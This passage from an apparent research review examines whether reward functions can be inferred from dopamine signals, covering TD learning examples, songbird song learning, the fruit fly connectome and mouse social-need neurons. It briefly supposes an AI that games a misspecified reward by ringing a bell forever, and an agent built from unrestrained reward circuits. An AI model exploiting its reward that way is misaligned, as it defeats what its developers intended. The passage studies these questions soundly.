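At first the animal expects nothing, so every value is 0 and the only error comes with the juice. The animal then adds a fraction of each error to the value of the state it has just left. If that fraction is a half, the first juice raises the value of the silence to 5. On the second trial, when the bell gives way to the silence, the error is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, which raises the value of the bell to 2.25. The juice now produces an error of only 5. On the third trial, an error of about 2 appears when the bell starts. After many trials, the silence is worth 10 and the bell 9.

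| What happens | Reward | δ before learning | δ after learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell starts | 0 | 0 | 0.9 × 9 − 0 = 8.1 |
| Bell stops | 0 | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 |
| Juice arrives | 10 | 10 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| Juice fails to arrive | 0 | 0 | 0 − 10 = −10 |

Before learning, the prediction error δ peaks when the juice arrives and equals the reward, but after learning it peaks when the bell rings. Someone who mistook the trained animal's dopamine signal for reward would conclude that the animal values the bell and not the juice.

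### Dopamine as a shaped reward

The formula for δ adds γV(s′) − V(s) to the reward. This term has the form of potential-based shaping with V as the potential, so δ is the true reward shaped by V as long as V stays fixed.

To recover the reward, an experimenter has to undo the shaping:

r = δ − γV(s′) + V(s)

This requires knowing V. An experimenter who has only recorded δ can assume any values and find rewards that fit. Here are three possibilities for the trained animal:

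| Assumed value of bell | Assumed value of silence | Reward when bell starts | Reward when bell stops | Reward for juice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 9 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

All three predict the same dopamine signal on a normal trial. Assuming that the animal has finished learning doesn't help distinguish them, because its expectations are accurate in each case.

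Withholding the juice narrows down the possible rewards. δ is 0 when the juice comes and −10 when it doesn't. The value of the silence is the same in both cases and cancels out, so if the animal's prospects afterwards are also the same, juice must be 10 better than no juice. We still can't tell whether the animal enjoys juice or hates missing it. The assumption of equal prospects may be roughly true for a sip of juice, but it is false for money. If someone's dopamine surges when they find a banknote, researchers can't tell from the surge whether the brain rewards money itself or just values what the money can buy.

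Mistakes here could matter to a developer. An AI that received a reward of 8.1 whenever a bell started, and nothing for anything else, would ring the bell forever if it could. The full shaped reward would prevent this by penalising the AI whenever it left the bell without getting juice. But experimenters would only know about that penalty if they had recorded what happens when no juice comes.

### Recovering the reward

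Mineault and colleagues suggest that researchers could infer rewards from prediction errors without full inverse reinforcement learning. They refer to TD(0), the learning rule in the juice example. Researchers would also need to know the value function, V.

Researchers might measure the value prediction, V, directly. The striatum is a promising place to look because it is a main input to the dopamine neurons. *Striatal and Tegmental Neurons Code Critical Signals for Temporal-Difference Learning of State Value in Domestic Chicks* discusses striatal neurons that may carry this prediction. But researchers would need V for every state they cared about, in the same units as the dopamine signal.

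Researchers could also record an animal that hasn't learned anything yet. If the predicted value V is 0 everywhere, the prediction error δ equals the reward. This works for juice in the laboratory, provided the animal wasn't born expecting some things to be good. It is much less useful for inferring the tastes of adult humans, who have been learning for decades.

A third option is to record every error from the first trial onward and add them up. In the example, the errors at the juice on the first three trials are 10, 5 and 2.5. Adding half of each error to the value of the silence gives values of 0, 5 and 7.5 at the start of those trials. Each trial's value and error add up to a reward of 10. An experimenter who wrongly assumed that the animal adds only a quarter of each error would calculate rewards of 10, 7.5 and 6.25. If the experimenter knew that the reward was constant, this apparent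 decline would reveal the mistake. But a real animal's reward declines as it drinks and becomes less thirsty, so the experimenter couldn't easily tell how much of the fall in the errors came from learning and how much from reduced thirst.

Mineault and colleagues recognise that dopamine signals depend on the animal's internal state and change over time. They also warn that dopamine neurons don't all carry the same signal.

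### Errors about things other than reward

In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) recorded dopamine in two parts of the striatum while rats learned that one neutral cue predicted another. The rats later learned that one of the cues predicted a reward. Dopamine tracked errors in predicting both the neutral cues and the reward. A burst of dopamine can therefore signal a surprise that is neither good nor bad.

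Dopamine signals also differ across the striatum. *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice* reports that signals in the sensorimotor part appeared mainly after outcomes, while signals in other parts also responded to cues. Models that learn the value of actions captured the main features of the signals in every part, so the differences are compatible with dopamine signaling some form of prediction error.

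The effects of dopamine also depend on the time scale. Markowitz and colleagues (2023), in *Spontaneous behaviour is structured by reinforcement without explicit reward*, recorded mice roaming an arena with no task, cues or reward. Dopamine in the sensorimotor striatum rose and fell as the mice made brief movements. Higher dopamine made their sequences of movements more varied over seconds, but over minutes it made the mice repeat the movements it had accompanied. The mice behaved as if they were trying to maximise dopamine, but this doesn't show that the movements were rewarding, because dopamine might have been reinforcing them for some other reason.

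### Learning to repeat an action

Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found evidence of such a reason. They trained mice to poke their noses into a port, listen to a burst of tones, and go left or right for water depending on whether the tones were mostly low or high. They recorded dopamine in the ventral striatum (near the front) and the tail of the striatum (at the back).

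Dopamine in the ventral striatum behaved like a reward prediction error. It rose when the mice got water and dipped when they didn't, and its response to the tones grew with training. In the tail of the striatum, dopamine rose when a mouse turned to the side opposite the recorded hemisphere, and it hardly responded to the water.

Greenstreet and colleagues argue that the tail of the striatum receives an action prediction error, the difference between the action an animal takes and the action its brain predicted from the situation. If a mouse turns left after hearing a tone and its brain had given that turn a probability of 0.9, the error is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. With a probability of 0.2, the error would be 0.8. Learning from this error makes the mouse more likely to repeat the action in that situation, whether or not the action was rewarded.

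Their experiments support this account in several ways:

- The signal in the tail shrank as the mice learned the task and their turns became more predictable. Changes in how they moved didn't explain most of the decline.
- When an unfamiliar noise replaced one of the sounds, the same turn produced a larger signal.
- Unexpectedly large or small rewards made no significant difference.
- Artificially releasing dopamine in the tail as the mice chose a side gradually made them more likely to choose that side. But the mice didn't seek out or avoid a place where they received the same stimulation.

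A learner that only repeats its past actions can't discover which action is right. In Greenstreet and colleagues' computer model, a system trained on reward prediction errors finds the right action first, and a second system trained on action prediction errors then makes it a stable habit. Mice showed a similar pattern. Switching off neurons in the tail of the striatum had little effect early in training, but increasingly disrupted the mice's choices once they were choosing correctly more than about 65% of the time.

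This resembles the habit process in Collins's model of human learning. It also means that anyone who assumed the signal in the tail was δ would wrongly conclude that mice find it rewarding to turn after an unfamiliar noise. It raises doubts about the correlation that *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* found between inferred rewards and dopamine in freely moving mice, since some of that dopamine might reflect how predictable their movements were.

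Even in the tail, dopamine seems to carry more than one signal. Other laboratories have found that dopamine there responds to threats such as puffs of air, and Greenstreet and colleagues saw threat responses in the same mice. They suggest that different groups of dopamine neurons carry the two signals. If so, researchers would have to record each group separately to interpret either signal.

### Prediction error or causal association?

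In 2022, Jeong and colleagues challenged the standard theory more fundamentally. They proposed that dopamine signals a causal association between events, and that animals learn by looking back from a reward to what came before it.

Suppose a bell rings 20 times, juice follows 10 of the rings, and juice never comes without a bell. The forward probability, that juice follows a bell, is 50%, while the backward probability, that a bell came before the juice, is 100%. If bells are otherwise rare, the high backward probability suggests that the bell is related to the juice. The animal can then use Bayes' rule to turn the backward probability into the forward one. According to *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, the theory also assumes that memories of possible causes last longer when rewards are further apart.

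*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports evidence for this view. The amount animals learned from each reward rose in direct proportion to the time between rewards. For example, if they needed 100 rewards when one came every minute, they would need only about 10 when one came every ten minutes. The total time needed to learn stayed about the same even when the number of rewards varied twentyfold. Standard models of prediction-error learning don't explain this. Their defenders could add a learning rate that rises with the interval, but the original theory gives no reason to expect one.

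Other evidence favours prediction errors. Qian and colleagues weakened the link between a cue and a reward by giving animals extra rewards, some without warning and others after a different cue. The extra rewards weakened the association more when they came without warning. A simple backward-looking learner should respond to both kinds in the same way, because both reduce the share of rewards that the original cue precedes.

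*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that animals may generalise between the cues. If some cue always comes before a reward, an animal may keep a general association between cues and rewards, which protects the original association. This could explain the result but needs a separate test. For example, the protection should weaken if the two cues are too different for animals to generalise between them.

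If the causal theory is right, subtracting values from a dopamine recording won't recover the reward. Under either theory, though, something else in the brain has to mark juice as worth learning about. Settling the dispute would tell researchers how to interpret dopamine, but they would still have to find out what that something is.

### Reward for singing well

The best evidence about rewards that a brain learns to compute comes from songbirds, which judge their own singing against a tutor's song. A young male zebra finch has usually memorised the tutor's song by about 35 days of age, and his own song settles at around 90 days. He doesn't need food rewards to learn to sing well. Researchers can measure the quality of his song without looking at dopamine, so they can check the dopamine signal against that measure.

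Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues (2016), in *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds*, made adult finches hear mistakes in their own songs. While a bird sang a chosen syllable, a speaker played a 50-millisecond sound over it about half the time. Of 125 midbrain neurons in 26 birds, 17 responded to these errors, including 13 of the 14 known to project to Area X, the part of the striatum that specialises in song. These neurons fired less after a distorted syllable and fired in a burst when the distortion didn't come, at the exact moment it would have.

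The bursts were larger for a syllable that the speaker distorted half the time than for one it distorted a fifth of the time, as we would expect if the birds had learned how likely each distortion was. When a silent bird heard recordings of distorted and normal songs, the neurons didn't respond differently to them, so the distortion was bad only when it resulted from the bird's own singing, not simply because the noise was unpleasant.

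These were adults hearing artificial errors. To study natural learning, Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025), in *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, recorded dopamine in Area X while six young finches practised between the ages of 61 and 100 days. They described each rendition of each of 25 syllables by 124 acoustic features and measured its distance from the version the bird eventually sang as an adult. They then compared that distance with the average distance of the previous 11 attempts. If the average was 5 units and the new attempt was 4 units away, it counted as 1 unit better than usual.

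Dopamine rose after the best 10% of attempts for 24 of the 25 syllables, and fell after the worst 10% for all of them. It increased with the quality of the current attempt and decreased with the quality of recent ones, so it behaved like a prediction error rather than a raw reward, which would have depended only on the current attempt. But in this case researchers can estimate the bird's expectation from its recent songs and add it back to the dopamine signal, which they usually can't do for other learned rewards.

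Over the next few hundred attempts, the birds' songs also tended to move towards the versions that had come with more dopamine.

Kasdin and colleagues measured progress towards the bird's own adult song, not the tutor's, which is a weakness in the design. If dopamine shapes the song, it will track progress towards the adult song whatever the bird was aiming for. A further analysis partly addresses this problem. When a bird was starting to include a sound from the tutor's syllable, attempts that contained the sound came with more dopamine.

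In *Dual neuromodulatory dynamics underlie birdsong learning*, Qi, Schreiner and colleagues (2025) independently found that dopamine tracked the quality of young finches' songs from one attempt to the next. The dissertation behind this work, *Dopamine Dynamics Drive Birdsong Learning* (Qi, 2024), measured quality as maturity, based on the age that an artificial network predicted from each syllable. Blocking one type of dopamine receptor slowed learning without reducing how much the birds sang. Learning therefore depends on dopamine, but this doesn't show that individual bursts determine which sounds a bird keeps.

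Qi and colleagues also found a second source of dopamine in the same region. Brain areas that control singing trigger its release through another chemical, acetylcholine, which is necessary for learning but doesn't track song quality. Dopamine therefore rises during singing partly for reasons unrelated to quality. Kasdin and colleagues removed this general rise by subtracting each syllable's average response for the day. This isolates the differences between better and worse attempts but discards any evidence about whether singing is rewarding in itself.

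Xiao and Roberts (2026) found in *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong* that, as the song matures, dopamine bursts move from its later parts towards its beginning, as they move from the juice to the bell. When the researchers suppressed dopamine signalling at the beginning of the adult song, the song gradually deteriorated. Anyone who recorded only adults might have concluded that the birds find it rewarding to start singing.

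### Singing to a female

A male songbird's reward signals change when a female is present. In *Dopaminergic error signals retune to social feedback during courtship*, Roeser, Gadagkar and colleagues (2023) recorded dopamine in adult males that could sing, drink or court a female. When a male sang to a female, the difference between his dopamine responses to normal and distorted syllables fell by about half. With a female present, thirsty males also went for water less often and had smaller dopamine responses to a light that signalled water.

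Dopamine in Area X responded to the female's calls. Calls made while the male was singing produced more than twice the response of calls made while he was silent. Recorded calls and knocking sounds produced no reliable response. A reward function for this bird would therefore need to include whom he is with and what he is doing, as well as how well he sings and how thirsty he is.

The signals also go to different places. Water produced dopamine responses in both Area X and a neighbouring part of the striatum, while song errors affected mainly Area X. This suggests that the brain sends at least some rewards only to the circuits that can use them. An AI that added all its rewards into a single number could not direct them separately in this way.

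### Where the target comes from

*Fluorescent Biosensors for Neurotransmission and Neuromodulation* describes experiments in which young finches copied the song of a live adult but not a song played from a loudspeaker. The live adult's song triggered dopamine release in a brain area that controls song, and the recording didn't. When researchers artificially activated this dopamine pathway while the loudspeaker played, the birds learned the recorded song. The dopamine response to a live companion therefore seems to help determine which song becomes the standard by which the bird later judges his own singing.

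This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to understand how human values grow out of simpler drives. But researchers already knew what the finches were trying to learn and could measure how close the birds came. Nobody has a comparable measure of how closely someone's conduct matches their idea of justice.

The songbird's reward function is also not fully known. *A role for descending auditory cortical projections in songbird vocal learning* (Mandelblat-Cerf et al., 2014) examines a pathway that could carry information about errors in the song from cortex-like areas to the dopamine neurons. But Kasdin and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how the brain stores the target song or compares it with what the bird sings.

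## What does the fully mapped learning circuit of the fruit fly show?

Recordings of dopamine show when a teaching signal arrives, but not what triggered it. In the fruit fly, researchers can follow the signal back towards its source because they have a connectome (a map of neurons and the synapses between them) of the mushroom body, the fly's main learning centre. This small, heavily studied circuit is a good place to test whether researchers can infer a reward function from a connectome.

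### How the mushroom body learns

Flies use the mushroom body mainly to learn about smells. Each half of the brain contains about 2,000 Kenyon cells, which represent odours. A Kenyon cell receives input from about six neurons that carry information about smells, and it fires only when several of them are active at once. The circuit also inhibits all the Kenyon cells together. Any one odour therefore activates only a small percentage of them, which helps keep memories of different odours separate.

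The Kenyon cells send long parallel fibres through 15 compartments and connect to output neurons in each one. About 20 types of dopamine neuron deliver teaching signals to the compartments. *The connectome of the adult Drosophila mushroom body provides insights into function* (Li, Lindsey and colleagues, 2020) added 14 types of output neuron to the 22 already known. Activating some output neurons attracts the fly, and activating others repels it.

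If dopamine reaches a compartment while a Kenyon cell is active, that cell's synapses onto the compartment's output neurons usually become weaker. Rewards mostly release dopamine where the output neurons promote avoidance, so a fly comes to approach an odour by losing its tendency to avoid it. Punishments do the opposite. A simple version of the rule is

new strength = old strength × (1 − αkd)

where k is 1 if the Kenyon cell is active and 0 if it isn't, d is the amount of dopamine, and α sets how much one pairing can weaken the synapse.

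*Twists to Classical Conditioning of Adult Drosophila* describes the standard experiment. Hungry flies smell one odour with sugar for two minutes and another odour without it, then choose between the two in a T-shaped maze. Suppose each odour activates 100 Kenyon cells, 10 of which respond to both odours. Each cell has one synapse of strength 1 onto an approach neuron and another onto an avoidance neuron. Sugar releases dopamine only in the avoidance neuron's compartment, with d = 1 and α = 0.4.

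| | Input to approach neuron | Input to avoidance neuron | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either odour before training | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Sugar odour after training | 100 | 60 | 40 towards approach |
| Other odour after training | 100 | 96 | 4 towards approach |

The other odour changes slightly because 10 of its cells were active when the sugar came.

The fly might later smell the first odour again without getting sugar. *Integration of Parallel Opposing Memories Underlies Memory Extinction* proposes that flies unlearn an association by forming a second memory that opposes it. Here, punishment neurons would weaken the synapses onto the approach neuron. If the approach neuron's input also fell to 60, the balance would return to 0, and the fly would behave as if it had never learned the association, even though both sets of synapses had changed.

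### Tracing the teaching signals

Li and colleagues used a map of about 22,500 neurons from part of one female fly's brain to examine the inputs to all 158 dopamine neurons that serve the mushroom body. They found about 3,200 neurons connected to these dopamine neurons by at least five synapses. Many of the mushroom body's output neurons also connect back to the dopamine neurons, so what a fly has already learned can affect its later teaching signals.

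Otto, Pleijzier and colleagues (2020), in *Input Connectivity Reveals Additional Heterogeneity of Dopaminergic Reinforcement in Drosophila*, looked more closely at a compartment called γ5. Earlier experiments had linked its dopamine neurons to sugar, courtship and the absence of an expected shock. The team traced 821 neurons that feed into these dopamine neurons and those of two other compartments. The 20 dopamine neurons in γ5 fell into five subtypes with different shapes and largely different inputs. Only one subtype, with three neurons, received direct feedback from a particular output neuron. Behavioural experiments showed that this subtype helps flies revise old memories, while flies learn about sugar through other dopamine neurons.

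The map also suggested which neurons might carry rewards and punishments to the dopamine neurons. Otto and colleagues tested many of these with optogenetics, using 49 strains of fly that each had different neurons made sensitive to light. They switched these neurons on while the flies smelled an odour. Some strains later approached the odour, some avoided it, and others did neither. In a separate test, blocking one group of probable taste neurons during training abolished the flies' memory for sugar, which showed that the neurons were necessary for that memory, something the wiring alone could not have established.

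In June 2026, Bates, Phelps and colleagues, in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, published a map that joins an adult fly's brain to its nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal cord. It allowed them to trace a possible route from pain to learned behaviour:

1. Pain sensors in the legs connect to punishment dopamine neurons, including two types called PPL101 and PPL102.
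2. These can weaken the connection between whatever the fly is smelling and an output neuron called MBON20.
3. MBON20 connects to a neuron that makes the fly walk backwards, and probably inhibits it.

An odour with no painful associations would therefore activate MBON20 and suppress the retreat. Pairing the odour with pain would weaken that activation, leaving the fly freer to back away. Bates and colleagues write only that the neurons are "positioned to" have these effects, so the route is a hypothesis for experimenters to test.

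They also found that the mushroom body strongly influences only a small share of the neurons that link the brain and nerve cord, mostly those involved in walking and steering. The strongest influences on a fly's muscles usually come from sensors in the same part of the body. These teaching signals may therefore have little effect on much of what a fly does. Someone who inferred rewards from all of its behaviour could mistake a reflex for a preference.

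### Many teaching signals

In *Dopaminergic systems create reward seeking despite adverse consequences* (2023), Jovanoski, Duquenoy and colleagues traced 1,996 neurons that feed 86 reward dopamine neurons in γ5 and two other regions, β′2 and γ4. They sorted the inputs into groups of similar neurons and examined the 200 most strongly connected groups. Of these, 40 fed only β′2, 33 only γ5 and 8 only γ4, while 24 fed both β′2 and γ4. This arrangement would let the brain signal several kinds of reward separately. Other studies have linked different reward neurons to sweetness, nutrition, water, courtship and safety.

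The larva has a much smaller version of this system. Only eight pairs of its dopamine neurons serve the mushroom body, with one neuron of each pair in each half of the brain. Four pairs signal sugar rewards, and earlier work had linked the other four to punishment. In *Four individually identified paired dopamine neurons signal taste punishment in larval Drosophila*, Weber, Vogt and colleagues (2025) recorded those other four pairs while larvae tasted fructose or salt, which larvae find rewarding in small amounts and punishing in large ones.

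| Dopamine neuron | Weak salt | Strong salt | Fructose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN-c1 | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| DAN-d1 | No response | Rises | No response |
| DAN-f1 | No response | No response | Falls |
| DAN-g1 | No response | Rises | No response |
| Sugar-reward neurons | Fall | Fall | Rise |

Weber and colleagues conclude that each of the four neuron types encodes a different aspect of punishment, with some overlap. DAN-g1 is particularly important for learning about salt. DAN-f1 doesn't respond to salt, but other researchers found that it responds when they activate the larva's pain sensors. DAN-c1 is harder to describe as a punishment neuron because it responded to everything in the table. The recordings came from only five to seven larvae per neuron type and covered three taste solutions, a small sample of what a larva encounters.

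The usual test of whether activating a dopamine neuron punishes larvae is ambiguous. It compares larvae that smell an odour while the neuron is active with larvae that get the odour and the activation at different times. If the first group likes the odour less, researchers often conclude that the activation was punishing, but the second group may instead have learned that the odour is safe. Toshima, Behrad and colleagues (2026), in *Individual dopaminergic neurons induce unique, yet overlapping combinations of behavioural modulations*, compared both groups with control larvae that went through the same training but lacked the light-sensitive dopamine neurons. Activating DAN-d1, DAN-f1 or DAN-g1 alone produced only a safety memory. Larvae learned to dislike the odour itself only when the researchers activated DAN-f1 and DAN-g1 together, or most of the brain's dopamine neurons.

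Reward signals don't simply add up in adults either. Jovanoski and colleagues taught flies to approach an odour by activating the β′2 and γ4 neurons together. When they also activated some of the γ5 neurons, the flies approached the odour less. Activating γ5 neurons alone had produced no detectable learning, so the γ5 signal seems to change the effect of the others. A reward function that added the channels together with fixed weights would not capture this interaction.

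### Hunger and thirst

A fly learns much less from sugar when it isn't hungry. Flies that eat their fill after training also perform worse on the memory test, so hunger affects whether they use what they have learned. Water rewards depend on thirst in the same way.

*Systematic analysis of mushroom body-innervating dopaminergic neuron activity in different physiological states* (Lee, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) summarises which dopamine neurons flies need to remember each reward. The Greek letters are the names of compartments or groups of compartments.

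| Reward | Short-term memory | Long-term memory |
|---|---|---|
| Water | γ4 | β′1 |
| Sugar | β′2 and γ4 | α1, β1, β2 and γ5 |

Hunger and thirst may mainly affect how dopamine neurons respond to a reward, rather than how active they are when no food or water is present. Lee and colleagues deprived flies of water for 16 hours or food for 24, and found no significant difference in the general activity of 13 types of dopamine neuron or in the amount of an enzyme they use to make dopamine, though the measurements might have missed small or brief changes. But when Jovanoski and colleagues gave flies sugar or water, the dopamine neurons' responses did depend on the flies' needs.

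Hunger also affects learning from punishment. *Compensatory enhancement of input maintains aversive dopaminergic reinforcement in hungry Drosophila* reports that starved flies learned slightly better from electric shocks than fed flies did. Feeding them for three hours removed the difference, and thirst had no such effect.

Jovanoski and colleagues also bypassed these controls by training hungry flies to associate an odour with artificial activation of the β′2 and γ4 neurons. About half of the flies later went towards the odour despite 90-volt shocks, whereas flies trained with sugar avoided the shocks. Most of the artificially trained flies also preferred the odour to one that came with real sugar. The artificial signal seems to have made the odour unusually attractive, interfered with the flies' response to punishment and reduced their interest in food. A developer who copied these reward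 neurons without the circuits that normally restrain them might get an agent that behaves like these flies.

### Prediction errors in the fly

In the worked example, sugar releases the same amount of dopamine every time. If the dopamine neurons signalled reward prediction errors, the release would shrink as the fly learned to expect sugar. The feedback from output neurons makes this shrinking possible, because it could carry a prediction of the reward, based on the odour, to the dopamine neurons.

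In *Learning with reinforcement prediction errors*, Bennett, Philippides and Nowotny (2021) built a model of the mushroom body that works this way. Its output neurons learned to predict rewards and punishments accurately. But a version with some hypothetical connections explained more of the physiological data than one limited to the experimental evidence.

Real flies do respond to some prediction errors. In *Dopaminergic mechanism underlying reward-encoding of punishment omission during reversal learning in Drosophila*, McCurdy, Sareen and colleagues (2021) found that reward dopamine neurons are activated when an expected punishment doesn't come. Similarly, flies seem to need punishment neurons to learn that an expected reward is no longer coming. This suggests that the fly may divide prediction errors between two sets of neurons, but it doesn't show that either set subtracts an expected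 reward from an actual one, which the theory requires.

Researchers often test for prediction errors by looking for blocking. An animal first learns that odour X predicts a reward, then gets the same reward after X and a new cue Y together. If it learns only from errors, it should learn little about Y, because X already predicts the reward. Terao and Mizunami (2017), in *Roles of dopamine neurons in mediating the prediction error in aversive learning in insects*, found blocking in crickets. They acknowledge that competition between the two cues could also cause it, but report a related effect, "auto-blocking", that they think only prediction errors can explain. Bennett and colleagues showed that a learner can use prediction errors without displaying blocking, so the absence of blocking in flies does not rule them out.

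The connectome could help settle the question by identifying the output neurons that feed back to a particular dopamine neuron. Experimenters could silence those output neurons, then give the fly sugar after an odour it has learned. If the dopamine response grew back to its level before training, the feedback was probably carrying the prediction. The experimenters would then have measured something close to the raw reward, which is hard to do in mammals.

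### A reward signal that repels

In *Dual roles of Drosophila reward-encoding dopamine neurons*, Lozada-Perdomo, Chen and colleagues (2025) expected that activating the fly's reward neurons would make it eat more. When they activated the whole population of these neurons with light, the flies ate less sugar, ran and turned as if escaping, and avoided the parts of the arena where the light was on. But when an odour accompanied the same activation for one minute, the flies were later strongly attracted to that odour.

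Lozada-Perdomo and colleagues think both effects involve the same output neurons. The dopamine neurons weaken the Kenyon cells' connections to the avoidance neurons, but may also excite the avoidance neurons directly. This explanation is plausible because connectomes show direct synapses between dopamine neurons and output neurons. However, nobody recorded the output neurons in this experiment.

In the worked example, the trained odour gives the approach neuron an input of 100 and the avoidance neuron an input of 60. If active dopamine neurons added 50 to the avoidance neuron's input, raising it to 110, the fly would leave. When the dopamine neurons stopped firing, the input would fall back to 60 and the odour would attract the fly again. Lozada-Perdomo and colleagues observed this pattern in flies, which approached the trained odour when it came alone but avoided it when the light came on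 with it.

The repulsion could be an artefact of the experiment, because a natural reward may never activate the whole population of reward neurons together. Activating any of four smaller groups made an odour attractive without repelling the flies, and one group strongly attracted them at once. Another laboratory used the same method to target the whole population and found that adult flies preferred the light, a disagreement that Lozada-Perdomo and colleagues can't explain. In larvae, Toshima and colleagues found that activating most of the equivalent neurons was attractive immediately.

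Small details of these experiments can change the results. Toshima and colleagues found that activating DAN-d1 produced a memory in dim light but not in light ten times as bright. For DAN-f1, the conditions under which larvae showed their memory depended on which light-sensitive protein the researchers used.

Still, the adult result shows a problem with inferring rewards from behaviour. Where the flies went during activation would suggest that the activation was punishing, but testing them afterwards would suggest that it was rewarding. The later test is more relevant to a developer who wants a training signal, because it measures what the flies learned.

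### Could anyone write down the fly's reward function?

Instead of the single number in a textbook reward function, an adult fly would need a list of about 20, one for each type of dopamine neuron:

dᵢ = fᵢ(what the fly senses, the state of its body, what it has learned to expect)

Here dᵢ is the activity of dopamine neurons of type i. Some types would need several functions, since Otto and colleagues found five subtypes in γ5 alone.

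Researchers can already fill in parts of this list. They know, for example, that sugar activates certain neurons in a hungry fly and that shocks activate others. They can't yet write the functions themselves, because they don't know how the dopamine neurons combine their thousands of inputs. Shuai, Sammons and colleagues (2025), in *Driver lines for studying associative learning in Drosophila*, note that even sugar signals reach the mushroom body through largely uncharacterised pathways. They count about 400 types of neuron with strong connections to the mushroom body's output or dopamine neurons. Their new collection of fly strains, which lets experimenters target particular cell types, covers only 30 of these.

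Even if researchers knew every function, they would still have to separate the reward in dᵢ from the fly's expectations. They would also need to know how the channels interact, since activating several neurons together can teach a fly something that activating any one of them alone does not.

The larva is a more realistic target. With eight dopamine neurons to record, a laboratory could measure how each one responds to many tastes, temperatures and painful stimuli, in hungry and well-fed animals. This would produce a large table of responses rather than a compact formula, but researchers could use it to predict what a larva would learn in new situations and then test those predictions.

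### What the wiring leaves out

A connectome doesn't directly show how strong a synapse is, so researchers usually estimate the strength of a connection by counting its synapses. In the worked example, learning weakens 100 synapses by 40% without removing any, so a map that only counted synapses would look the same before and after training.

The count also depends on which connections are ignored. Li and colleagues found that a typical dopamine neuron has 31 input neurons if they count only connections with at least five synapses, and six if they raise the threshold to ten synapses. Some of the 25 excluded inputs might matter when many of them are active together.

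Bates and colleagues used synapse counts to estimate how much any neuron influences any other, but their scores don't distinguish excitation from inhibition. If MBON20 excited the backward-walking neuron instead of inhibiting it, the score would be the same but the predicted behaviour would be the opposite. They used a separate program to predict which chemical each neuron releases, which helps show whether it excites or inhibits others. They warn that the scores are "no substitute for experiments." Only 18% of the synapses they detected had an identified cell on both sides, though the map should improve as others correct it.

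The effect of a chemical signal also depends on the cell that receives it. *Nicotinic receptor in dopamine neurons mediates learned odor choice* explains that a dopamine neuron's output varies with the type and location of its receptors as well as its connections. Neuropeptides add another complication because they can act beyond the synapse. *Cellular source and circuit context organize functional specificity in the Drosophila NPF system* compares four cell types that release the neuropeptide NPF. In earlier work, activating one of these types made flies prefer the place where it happened, but activating the other types tested did not.

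A connectome also comes from one dead animal at one moment. Its wiring doesn't show whether the fly was hungry, and another fly's wiring may differ. Shuai and colleagues found that one set of output neurons varied strikingly between flies and between the two sides of the same brain. Bates and colleagues tested their fly's behaviour before preserving its brain, and found that it turned right in 70% of 582 choices, a stronger bias than most flies have.

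### From flies to mammals

Li and colleagues believe that flies and mammals share the circuit logic that lets them learn quickly without losing old memories. They note that the mushroom body is arranged much like the mammalian cerebellum. The cerebellum has granule cells where the mushroom body has Kenyon cells, and Purkinje cells where it has output neurons, while climbing fibres deliver the teaching signals. Weber and colleagues compare the larva's dopamine system to the basal ganglia. Both comparisons may be useful, but because the fly circuit resembles two very different parts of the mammalian brain, it is an uncertain guide to the details of either.

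The evidence for a similar division of dopamine signals is stronger. In mice, activating dopamine neurons in one part of the midbrain makes the animals prefer the place where it happens, while activating dopamine neurons that supply the tail of the striatum strengthens avoidance. Rats and mice will also keep stimulating their own dopamine neurons despite punishment, much like Jovanoski and colleagues' flies. Researchers looking for a mammal's rewards should therefore expect several teaching signals, some of which interfere with each other.

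Researchers shouldn't expect dopamine neurons to do the same jobs in mammals as in flies. Toshima and colleagues found that a single dopamine neuron in the fly larva can affect both learning and movement, whereas most researchers think that mammals use different populations of dopamine neurons for the two. Mammals are also harder to study this way. Fly researchers can find the same few neurons in one animal after another, but a mammal's dopamine neurons are far more numerous, and different kinds lie mixed together.

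The fly's best-understood rewards also begin with things it can sense directly, such as sugar and water. A reward for friendship or honesty would depend on concepts that a brain has to learn first, and the fly's wiring is little help in explaining how evolution could have specified such a reward.

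## How do innate social rewards work in mammals, and how do they attach to learned ideas?

Mammals find company rewarding. This preference seems harder for a genome to specify than a taste for sugar, but researchers have found some of the cells responsible in mice.

### A mouse's need for company

In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis* (2025), Liu, Rahman and colleagues in Catherine Dulac's Harvard laboratory separated adult female mice from their sisters for up to five days, then reunited them for ten minutes. The researchers used females because isolated males often fight or try to mate. The longer a mouse had been alone, the more contact it sought, although the effect stopped growing after five days. After five days alone, an hour together was enough to satisfy the need for company. This need therefore behaves like a homeostatic drive such as hunger.

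In the medial preoptic nucleus, part of the hypothalamus, some neurons were active while a mouse was alone and fell silent when it had company. Others did the opposite. Neither hunger nor physical restraint activated these "isolation neurons" and "reunion neurons." Liu and colleagues then used light to switch each group on or off:

| Experiment | Isolation neurons | Reunion neurons |
|---|---|---|
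| Switched on in mice living in a group | Mice sought more contact | No change in contact |
| Switched on in one part of an arena | Mice avoided that part | Mice preferred that part |
| Switched off in mice that had been alone | Mice sought less contact | No increase in contact |

Switching on the reunion neurons also made isolated mice seek less contact. The longer the researchers activated the isolation neurons before a reunion, the more contact the mice had afterwards, as if they had been alone for longer. Switching off the reunion neurons had no effect, possibly because the method missed some of them or because other cells also signal that a mouse has had enough company.

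Reunions triggered dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum. The reunion neurons connect to the midbrain area that supplies this dopamine, so they probably contribute to its release, but the experiments don't establish this.

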